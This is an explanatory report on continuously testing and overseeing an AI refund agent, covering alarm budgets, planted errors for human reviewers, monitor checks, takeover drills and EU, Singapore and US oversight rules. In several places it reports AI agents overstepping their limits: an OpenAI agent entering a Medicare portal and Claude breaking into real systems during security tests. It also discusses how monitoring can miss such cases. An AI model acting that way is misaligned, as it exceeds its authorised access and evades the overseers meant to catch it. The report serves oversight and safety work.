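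The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports the company's explanation that it planned to give a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and its admission that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for how it handled the response. Services Australia then lost a day and a half because nobody saw the email, and more time passed before senior officials heard.

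The shop should therefore set one deadline for detecting a fault and another for telling the people it affects. If its agent gets into a part of the payment company's system where it doesn't belong, someone should phone that company's security team the same day, even if nobody yet knows how it happened. A message to a shared inbox shouldn't count as notice until somebody replies.

### How many alarms people can handle

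Every alarm takes up someone's time, whether or not it is real:

hours of review per day = alarms per day × hours per alarm

One CUSUM chart with a false alarm every 274 days adds almost no work. If the shop keeps a separate chart for each of its 40 kinds of request, each with that false alarm rate, it gets about one false alarm a week. The checks on single acts create far more work because they run on every request. A check that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10,000 daily requests raises ten false alarms a day. If each takes 15 minutes to review, that adds two and a half hours of work a day. If the check wrongly flags 1%, it adds 25 hours, more than three full shifts.

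If the agent attempts something serious once a month and the checks raise ten false alarms a day, the reviewer sees about 300 false alarms for each real one. The reviewer is then likely to stop reading closely, as people do when they have to approve everything. The shop can calculate an acceptable false alarm rate from the time it has for review. If one person can spend an hour a day on alarms, enough to review four, the checks together can wrongly flag at most 0.04% of requests.

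Fixed rules, such as the $200 limit, rarely set off false alarms, so they can wake someone up. Vaguer signs of trouble can go on a list for the next morning. The shop should count how often each kind of alarm leads to action, and rewrite or remove those that almost never do.

### Retesting after incidents and changes

Once the shop has fixed a fault, it should turn the incident into a test. Staff start from the run record and write the simplest request that makes the faulty version fail. They confirm that the repaired version passes, then write a few variations, because a repair may cover only the original case. After the duplicate kettle refund, for instance, they would test what happens when the payment service's reply is lost during a large refund or a refund on an order with several items. The new cases go into the replay set, and some become planted cases or deliberate faults.

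At Anthropic, Claude adds every resolved incident to a file of lessons, with the cause and the fix, and reads the file at the start of each new investigation. Recurring patterns go into its standing instructions. These notes should speed up the next diagnosis, but they can't replace a test that fails when the fault returns.

Many faults begin with a change, so the shop also has to decide which changes require new tests. IMDA's list of triggers includes new models and tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new legal requirements. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refining a prompt.

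Such changes may not be minor. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes: a new default amount of reasoning, a caching change that dropped some of the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt change meant to shorten answers. None of them replaced the model, so a team that retested only after model updates would have missed all three.

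| Change | Tests before the change applies to all requests |
|---|---|
| New model, tool or refund rules | Replay, a shadow run, then staged release |
| Higher limits or wider permissions | Replay, attempts to exceed the new limits, and a person's approval |
| Prompt wording, amount of reasoning, caching | Replay 2,000 old requests overnight |
| New products or customers | New planted cases and more grading of those requests |

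Grading more requests is worthwhile in the first days after any change. The anytime-valid test needs about 475 grades to catch a rise to 2%, so grading 600 requests a day instead of 200 cuts the average delay from 2.4 days to less than one. The extra 400 grades cost $600 a day, compared with $7,500 for each day the fault continues.

### Agents that watch for faults

Some operators now use agents to look for trouble and investigate alarms. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Its engineers assigned a separate Claude to each component of the new system for managing that code. Each of these "superfans" reads its component's logs and measurements and looks for anything strange. Anthropic also keeps conventional alerts, but says they "seem one-dimensional by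 comparison" because the superfans notice subtle and new problems.

*Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes that passage and calls the approach the obvious way forward. Congdon, a software engineer, built a prototype in which an agent reads a service's code and writes a plan for what to monitor. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, a second agent investigates anything it flags, and people handle the cases that need human attention. Congdon found that this gave cleaner signals and used far less computing than having an agent do all the monitoring. It also caught faults in systems that Congdon didn't understand.

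Another Anthropic team uses Claude as the first responder when the system that automatically tests its code breaks down. Claude reads every relevant alert and decides whether to wake the engineer on call. An example instruction is to wake the engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Engineers can correct its theories, and review and merge the code fixes it proposes.

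Neither Anthropic nor Congdon reports how many faults these agents miss or how many false alarms they raise, and Anthropic sells the product it describes. The agents also watch software whose faults produce errors within seconds, whereas the shop wouldn't know about most failures until somebody graded them the next day. Nor could the shop copy the five-minute rule, because its agent handles only about 35 requests in that time, so a single failure would push the failure rate above 2%. A watching agent could still help by noticing that refunds for one kettle had tripled overnight and collecting the relevant run records before the person on call starts investigating.

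## Testing the people and monitors who oversee the agent

Suppose the reviewer who approves the shop's large refunds hasn't rejected one for a month, and the monitor hasn't raised an alarm. The record would look the same whether the agent made no mistakes or the reviewer approves everything and the monitor detects nothing. To find out which is true, the shop has to give both of them some errors to catch.

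### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports face an extreme form of this problem because bombs in baggage are so rare. A screener could work for decades without seeing one, so a record with no missed bombs doesn't show whether the screener would notice one. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which many countries require: software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get more practice at finding threats, and airports learn which screeners find too few.

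*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the messages that screeners see. If the screener raises the alarm on a fictional threat, a message reveals that it was fictional. If the screener doesn't react in time, a message reports the miss. A third message appears when the screener raises the alarm but the software hadn't inserted anything. The third message matters most for safety, because without it a screener might dismiss a real gun as another test.

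The same researchers asked whether the results measure individual screeners fairly. They recommend pooling many results per person and using a large, representative set of images, since the angle of a threat and the clutter around it affect how hard it is to see. Some images are also unrealistic, with visible traces of editing or implausible scenarios, so Riz à Porta and Schwaninger's team had screeners rate a sample of them.

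Projected images also test only the X-ray screeners at a checkpoint. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had been projecting fictional threats for years. The testers had to get past body scanners and searches as well as X-ray screeners, so the figure doesn't show that the projected images had failed. However, only an undercover test of the whole checkpoint could have revealed the problem.

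### Why rare targets get missed

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, measured how much rarity alone affects detection. Volunteers looked for a tool among semi-transparent pictures of other objects on a noisy background, somewhat like the contents of an X-rayed bag, and the researchers varied how often a tool was present.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed |
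|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, volunteers gave up sooner, often in less time than it usually took to find one.

One explanation for people missing more targets when targets are rare was that they get into the habit of pressing "no" and realise their mistake a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in a harder search, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

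Wolfe and colleagues returned to the problem in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). They concluded that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, though they don't become worse at telling a target from clutter. Several attempts to change this failed, but interrupting the search with short bursts of retraining worked. During these bursts, targets were common and volunteers learned at once whether they were right. The benefit lasted into the next stretch of rare targets without feedback.

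Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested radiologists at work by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The session also differed from the clinic in other ways; for example, the readers knew they were in a study. Gur and colleagues (2003) had earlier found that varying the share of abnormal cases between 2% and 28% had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists read chest images in a laboratory.

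Checking a refund request against rules isn't much like searching a picture, so the shop shouldn't assume the 30% figure applies to its reviewers. But the errors they look for are rarer than the targets Wolfe's volunteers searched for, since the agent gets only 0.5% of requests wrong.

### Planting errors among the cases sent for approval

Each day, a person decides whether to approve the 20 refunds above $200 that the shop's agent proposes. If the agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, the reviewer sees a real error about once every ten days. The shop can add one planted error a day. Staff take an old request with a known right outcome, change the customer's details, and write a wrong proposal in the agent's name, such as a $640 refund for a camera that arrived 45 days ago. The case appears on the reviewer's usual screen but doesn't go to the agent, because it tests the reviewer. After deciding,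 the reviewer gets a message saying that the case was planted.

The planted errors should cover everything the reviewer is supposed to check, including the agent's summary. IMDA says Tencent's coding tool, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands in plain language before a user approves them. That helps, but a user may then read only the explanation. Some of the shop's planted errors should therefore pair an order with a sensible summary that doesn't match it.

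Suppose after 20 days the reviewers have caught 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. The 95% interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, runs from about 46% to 88%, so they might be missing as few as one error in eight, or more than half. Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either way takes about 80 planted errors, or nearly three months at one a day, and narrowing it to 5 points takes about 320. If five reviewers share the work, each needs more than a year to see 80, so the shop should pool the results and judge the approval step as a whole.

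A reviewer who rejects every refund catches all 20, so the catch rate should be reported alongside the number of wrong rejections. To get that number, someone has to regrade the real refunds the reviewer rejected and count how many should have been approved.

One planted error a day raises the share of wrong proposals from 0.5% to about 5%. If refund reviewers resemble Wolfe's volunteers, the higher share should make them more attentive, so the 70% catch rate would apply only while the shop keeps planting errors. If the shop stops, the catch rate may fall, and the shop would no longer be measuring it.

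The cost of planting errors is easy to underestimate. If a bad large refund costs $1,000 on average, the agent's errors put $100 a day at risk. Raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% would save $30 a day, the cost of one hour of staff time. If the shop plants one error a day and each takes an hour to write, it only breaks even. Altering an old case instead would cost $5 if it took ten minutes.

The shop handles too few recalls for this method. It approves 24 a year, so it could reasonably plant perhaps four test cases. If the reviewers caught all four, their true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. Software that compares the product code in the batch with the manufacturer's recall notice is more useful to the shop.

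### Side effects of planted errors

Reviewers will learn any pattern in the planted errors, so the shop should choose the times at random, with no errors on some days and three on others. If the error always arrives at ten in the morning, they'll pay attention at ten. It is harder to keep reviewers from learning what kind of error to expect. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analysed millions of rounds of a phone game in which players search luggage for many different banned items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Frequent practice with some items evidently didn't make them good at finding the rest. If the shop plants only late returns, its reviewers may learn to check the date and skim the amount.

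The shop can check for this by having someone regrade a sample of approved refunds and comparing the catch rates on planted and real errors, much as it does with the agent's planted cases. That comparison will take many months, though, because there is only one real error every ten days.

Testing reviewers in secret can damage their trust. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain the Linux kernel, without asking them, to see whether they would catch the flaws. When Linux developers found out, they banned the university from contributing and rechecked hundreds of its earlier changes. The shop should tell reviewers beforehand that it plants errors and what it will use the results for. Reviewers whose jobs depend on their scores have good reason to reject anything doubtful, which will leave customers waiting for refunds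 they are owed.

A planted error can also lead to a real payment if the reviewer misses it and approves the refund. The payment tool should check each approved refund against the shop's register of tests and block any match. In case the block fails, the invented customer's card should belong to the shop. The phone number should too, since a careful reviewer might call it.

### What override rates and response times can show

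IMDA proposes signs of weak oversight that take less work to collect, since the shop can calculate them from its approval logs. One is the override rate, the share of the agent's actions that people reject or modify. IMDA warns that a low rate may mean people are approving actions without properly reviewing them.

But even a perfect reviewer of the shop's large refunds would reject only about three a month, and none in about half of all weeks. If the agent improved to one error in 2,000, the same reviewer would reject nothing in three months out of four. A high override rate can also mislead. At the agent's current error rate, someone who rejected 3% of refunds at random would have six times the perfect reviewer's override rate but catch only 3% of the errors.

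The override rate becomes informative when the shop compares it with the failure rate from its graded sample of the agent's proposals:

catch rate ≤ override rate / failure rate

If graders find that 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers override 0.3%, the reviewers catch at most 15% of the errors, even if every override was correct. This estimate doesn't require planting errors, but both rates are uncertain when failures are rare, and with 20 large refunds a day they stay uncertain for a long time.

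IMDA's other main sign is response time, since quick decisions may reflect fatigue or automation bias. A very short time is strong evidence of a poor review, because nobody can open the order, read the message and apply the rules in five seconds. A long time proves little, since the reviewer may have taken a break with the case open. Averages can also hide rushed reviews. If a reviewer approves 19 refunds in five seconds each and leaves the twentieth open for 57 minutes, the average is just under three minutes, about what a careful review should take. The shop should look at the median and at whether the reviewer opened the order. Even these measures stop working once reviewers know about them, because anyone can open an order and wait.

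IMDA also suggests using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from everyone else's. If the rest of a team approves everything without reading it, this analysis will flag the one reviewer who does read.

These signs are worth collecting because they take almost no effort to gather and cover every decision. The shop can use them to decide where to look more closely. If a reviewer's median review time is five seconds, the shop should give that reviewer more planted errors, and the number caught will show whether there is a problem.

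### Takeover drills and manual practice

After someone catches an error, someone also has to stop the agent and do its work. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The shop can test its control with a quarterly drill in which a manager announces a simulated fault, and the person on call has to pause payments, hand requests to staff and later restart the agent. The manager records how long each step takes. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, so in one drill a year, nobody should answer the first call, to test whether payments stay paused.

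A drill will probably expose a shortage of staff. A full day without the agent leaves 10,000 requests to handle, which is 500 hours of work. Ten staff members can do 80 hours of it and clear 1,600 requests, so they need to decide in advance which requests come first.

Overseers also need to remember how to do the work themselves. IMDA wants organisations to preserve employees' "tradecraft and foundational skills", partly so that the business can carry on if the agent fails. There is decent evidence on which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed some of the automation. Even pilots who seldom practised could still handle the controls. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared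 colonoscopies done without AI before and after four clinics introduced an AI tool that points out growths. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

If refund staff are like the pilots, they'll remember how to issue a payment but get worse at noticing odd requests. Their practice should therefore include disputes and gift sets as well as simple returns. The shop may already be able to provide this practice at no extra cost by rotating reviewers through grading the daily sample, which is the same as manual refund work except for the final click.

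### Checking monitors with known bad records

An automated monitor can stop working without anyone noticing. A software update may change the format of the run records, or someone may raise a threshold to reduce false alarms. The daily check for a drifting judge, which uses requests people have already graded, also works for other monitors. The shop could keep 100 records of known failures, taken from past incidents and graders' findings, and send the monitor ten a day.

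The passing score depends on the monitor. The software that compares the ledger with the run records should catch every duplicate payment, so a single miss means it is broken. The judge model catches only 80% of failures even when it is working normally. If the shop sets an alert for any day the judge catches five or fewer out of ten failures, the judge will trigger it by chance about once a month. If its sensitivity drops to 50%, it will do so on about six days in ten. The shop should also include correct records in the tests to count false alarms.

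The bad records should enter where real records do, and the test should end only when the alert reaches a person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows why the starting point matters. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Testing the search on known bad transcripts wouldn't have exposed the gap, because the search was never given the missing set.

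Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents was a sensible check, but four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search finds other kinds of incidents.

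The shop's test set will also go stale if it contains only failures that the monitor has already caught. The most useful additions are failures that graders found among requests the judge had passed. Some of these should stay hidden from whoever adjusts the judge. Otherwise, the judge may improve only on the test set.

### What METR made of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders can also test a monitor if they get access. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assesses the risk that its models will cause serious harm by acting against their developers' intentions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after its models' attacks on outside systems. An appendix to the risk report describes how Anthropic monitors its internal use of the models and evaluates the automated part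 of that monitoring.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree that the risk is probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities are limited. They give less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

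Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They assessed the company's account of its monitors but could not test the monitors on records known to be bad. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. The reviewers' criticism is more credible because they made it under these terms. Their agreement that the risk is low deserves less weight because it relies on what Anthropic told them. That judgment will also become outdated, since a risk that is low because of limited AI abilities will rise as those abilities improve.

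### Whether oversight will get harder

In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of how long today's methods for overseeing AI systems will keep working, summarised in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and did their own analysis. They divide what an overseer can examine into four parts: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions, and its messages to other AI systems.

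The study concludes that existing methods mostly work well on current systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode, such as models reasoning in readable text. Newer methods aren't mature enough to compensate for this loss. The study identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Interviews and analysis can't establish how likely each one is, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether monitoring and blocking a model's actions will be enough to prevent harm.

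The shop is less exposed than an AI developer because its most reliable monitor compares payments with records without reading the agent's reasoning. It is more exposed where it relies on a judge model to interpret what the agent wrote. AISI adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. The shop will at least notice if the judge's daily score on known bad records drops after a change of model.

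## What laws and official guidance count as human oversight

So far the shop has chosen between tests and approvals by comparing what they cost with the harm they prevent, but the law can narrow that choice. The main texts in the EU, Singapore and the US call for checking AI systems while they are in use, and most don't require a person to approve every action. But testing alone doesn't satisfy any of them. People must also be able to intervene in an individual case, stop the system, or answer to whoever it affected.

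### Whether the EU AI Act covers refunds

The human oversight duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device (Annex I), and others because of their purpose (Annex III). The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas Annex III covers, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Retail refunds aren't among them, so these duties almost certainly don't apply to the refund agent.

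The refund agent would fall under Annex III if the shop also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments, because it would then be assessing people's creditworthiness. Splitting the work between two systems might not avoid this. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) explains that the Commission's draft treats linked systems as a single one if each system's output influences decisions. A refund agent that passed customers' return histories to a credit-scoring system could therefore become part of a high-risk system.

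The shop must also be careful how it tests its own staff, because Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate workers' performance. The shop doesn't need AI to count the planted errors that a reviewer catches, but a model that ranked the reviewers could be high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment delaying key obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the requirements for Annex III systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for Annex I systems start on 2 August 2028. Until then, any account of what the Act accepts as oversight is an interpretation of the text, because there is no enforcement to check it against.

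There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the ordinary rules for AI systems cover agents, which aren't a separate category. It calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary" and doesn't address how people should oversee an agent that acts thousands of times a day. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists further guidelines the Commission has planned, including some on applying the high-risk requirements in practice.

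### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 is the Act's main provision on human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. (A provider is whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.) The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For an agent that decides on instalments, testing would cover them unevenly:

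| Overseers must be able to | What testing contributes | What else the shop needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Graded samples and planted cases measure both | Someone who reads the results |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Planted errors show how strong it is | Training |
| Interpret the output correctly | Little | A clear record of each decision and its grounds |
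| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | It finds some of the decisions that need reversing | Access to single cases, and the authority to change them |
| Stop the system safely | Alarms show when to stop it | A pause control that works |

A team that graded its samples perfectly but couldn't reverse a decision would not meet Article 14. But the article doesn't clearly require a person to approve each decision. Its last paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The drafters would have had much less reason to add this rule if the article's general rules already required someone to confirm every output.

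The phrase "in any particular situation" is the best argument for a stricter reading. If the shop grades 2% of decisions, nobody looks at the other 98%, and a person can hardly decide to override a decision without seeing it. The shop could partly address this by holding each refusal of credit overnight and sending the doubtful ones to staff, who could change the outcome before the shop tells the customer. Whether that is enough may depend on how much harm a wrong refusal does. An authority could reasonably accept it for a $300 instalment plan and reject it for a mortgage.

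### Duties of the organisation that uses the system

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers (the organisations that use a high-risk system) to assign oversight to "natural persons" with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A judge model can help those people but can't replace them.

A deployer must also follow the provider's instructions. If they require a person to approve every refusal of credit, a shop can't switch to grading a sample because it calculates that sampling would be better. Under the article, the shop can organise its staff as it likes, but only to carry out the measures the provider has specified. A shop that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer, so it writes the instructions itself and must be able to justify them.

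Testing helps a deployer meet its duty to monitor the system, and the results can trigger other duties. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and promptly tell the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. An alarm about overpaid refunds wouldn't count as such a risk, but a graded sample in which the agent refused credit to one ethnic group far more often than to others probably would, and the shop would then have to pause the agent.

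Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Keeping an instalment agent's logs for only the 120 days in which customers can dispute a refund would therefore not be long enough.

### Monitoring after sale

Continuous testing fits best under Article 72, which requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. Providers must follow a written plan to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how a system performs, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Grading a sample of an agent's work each day would be active collection, unlike waiting for complaints, and would produce the kind of record the article calls for.

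The requirements a provider must evaluate under Article 72 of the EU AI Act include human oversight under Article 14. The provider therefore has to check whether people can still oversee the agent effectively, and monitoring only the agent's failure rate doesn't show this. Article 72 doesn't mention planted errors or takeover drills, but a provider would probably need something like them to evaluate oversight.

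The July amendment made the details less certain. The Commission previously had to adopt a binding act by February 2026, with a template for the plan and a list of its required contents. Now it has to issue only guidance and a template, by 2 September 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*, which prints both versions). Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months before the duties apply. That is little time to collect a baseline failure rate, so providers would do better to start now than to wait for the template.

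DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a joint statement of 16 November by the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers. According to the paper's abstract, the statement calls for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. The statement is advice and doesn't change the Act.

### One customer's right to a person

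The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and may already cover the refund agent if the shop has customers in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

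It isn't settled whether refusing a $40 refund is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. In 2021, an Amsterdam court applied the article to the ride-hailing company Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' earnings, noting that they affected the drivers' rights under their contracts. A refund can be a contractual right too, although drivers depend on their earnings more than most customers depend on $40. The shop would be unwise to assume that all its refusals are too small to count.

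Adding a person doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it dismissed for suspected fraud, but in 2023 Amsterdam's appeal court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. That December, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing an automated credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the choice. A reviewer who spends 29 seconds on each refund would be a weak defence in such a case. Results from tests with planted errors would be much better evidence that the review was real.

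A low failure rate doesn't answer a customer's claim under Article 22, because a customer who is owed $640 isn't helped by the agent being right about nearly everyone else. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses about 12 customers a day, or 0.5% of its 2,500 daily refusals. If graders check a random 2% of requests, they will see about one of these wrong refusals every four days, and the rest will stand.

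The shop sorted its actions by how much a mistake could cost it, so it put refusals in the group that it only tests. But Article 22 protects the customer, and a refusal harms the customer. Having staff review every refusal would take 125 hours and cost $3,750 a day. The shop could offer human intervention more cheaply by letting any refused customer ask for a person. If 4% do, and each case takes ten minutes, staff need about 17 hours a day, which costs $500. The person must be able to change the decision and should look at the evidence afresh. Offering review on request is enough only if the shop can rely on the contract or consent exception and customers can easily find out how to ask.

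### Singapore's framework

Singapore has gone further than the EU in writing guidance specifically for agents. IMDA's framework is voluntary, and version 1.5, from May 2026, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. It recommends human approval at selected points and automated monitoring for the rest, on the grounds that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

Those points include high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as final decisions in healthcare or law, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may also set stricter limits. IMDA gives the example of X0PA, a recruitment software company whose agents score and rank job candidates, while human recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to shortlist and finally select. Testing supplements these approvals, and IMDA wants organisations to audit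 the approvals too.

The framework briefly recommends that organisations keep testing agents after deployment to make sure that they work as expected and that neither model drift nor changes in their surroundings have affected them. It sets no sample size, frequency or tolerable failure rate, and it doesn't specify who should grade the results. A shop could claim to follow the recommendation whether it graded ten refunds a year or 200 a day. A single number would hardly suit both a payroll agent and one that drafts reports, but IMDA could have asked organisations to set their own numbers in advance and justify them. MDDI announced in January 2026 that IMDA was preparing separate guidelines for testing agents, which may fill some of these gaps.

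### US agencies and large developers

In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The rules don't bind a private shop, but they would matter to a tax agency that used a similar agent to refund overpayments, if the agent's output was the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. OMB calls such uses "high-impact".

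For these uses, the memo requires agencies to test the system before release, assess its likely impact, and monitor it afterwards. It separately requires trained operators, suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who want to appeal. Continuous testing would meet much of the monitoring requirement if people periodically reviewed the results, but it wouldn't meet the others. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in some circumstances. Agencies must also work out for themselves how to monitor, and Rao and colleagues find that validated methods are lacking.

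Other rules apply to the companies that develop the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish how they use outside assessors. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm. It also usually calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models.

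A duplicate kettle refund is far below these thresholds, and testing refunds satisfies none of these rules. The shop can't count on hearing about its supplier's incidents, because California's reports go to the state's emergency services office, not to customers. If the shop wants to know when to retest, its contract should require the supplier to notify it of incidents.

### Whether oversight rules can do harm

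Most of these texts assume that people can do what the rules require. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green cites experiments to argue that people mostly can't perform these roles, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases.

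On this view, an oversight rule can do harm by giving false reassurance, which leads agencies to adopt flawed systems they might otherwise have had to reject, and by shifting blame from the people who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both before going ahead.

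So the shop's approval step counts as a safeguard only once the shop has measured its catch rate. But Green's criticism applies to testing too. Suppose the shop's rules require the agent to refuse everyone who has lost a receipt, even when the purchase is in the shop's own database. If the agent complies, graders who check it against those rules will find no failures, and the shop could publish an excellent score for a system that treats customers badly. Someone also has to judge the rules themselves, because the failure rate only measures how often the agent breaks them.

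Green's evidence comes largely from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer can't look up the answer to that. Refund reviewers can check a delivery date, so they may do better, but the shop should find out by testing them.

Others approach oversight through responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that an outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. That person needn't have approved the particular action. A stricter view, common in medicine and law, is that only someone who made a decision can answer for it.

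The first version is compatible with testing. At PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's examples, the owner of a report-drafting agent remains accountable for its responsible use, while other teams advise on risk, build and monitor the agent, and check each draft. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a similar division for developers of general-purpose models. These developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

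Someone who is named as responsible for an AI agent but not given the resources to oversee it can become a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A refund manager who is responsible for an agent therefore needs its test results and the authority to pause it without asking anyone.

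Under the stricter view, testing can't replace a decision-maker, however good the results. That seems too demanding for small refunds, since a member of staff who reopens a contested case can take responsibility for the outcome then. The stricter view is more persuasive where reopening the case comes too late, as with a recall payment that has already gone out. The two views conflict most over a reviewer who signs everything and catches almost nothing. Under the stricter view, there is still someone to hold responsible, but by Green's standard the signature makes matters worse because it hides that nobody is checking.

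### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor of the refund agent should pick the cases and try out the controls, because a summary written by the shop shows only what the shop chose to include. The auditor should ask for:

- The list of everything the agent can do, with the reason each action needs approval or only testing. The auditor should also watch the payment tool reject an unapproved $201 refund from a test account.
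- Run records and ledger entries for 30 requests that the auditor draws from the web form's own list, including some refusals.
- The sampling plan, with the date when the shop adopted it, and every grade since the last change of model, prompt or rules. Voucher requests and other weak spots should have their own failure rates and upper limits.
- The number of planted errors that reviewers of large refunds received and caught, together with their wrong rejections. Override rates and response times can support these figures but not replace them.
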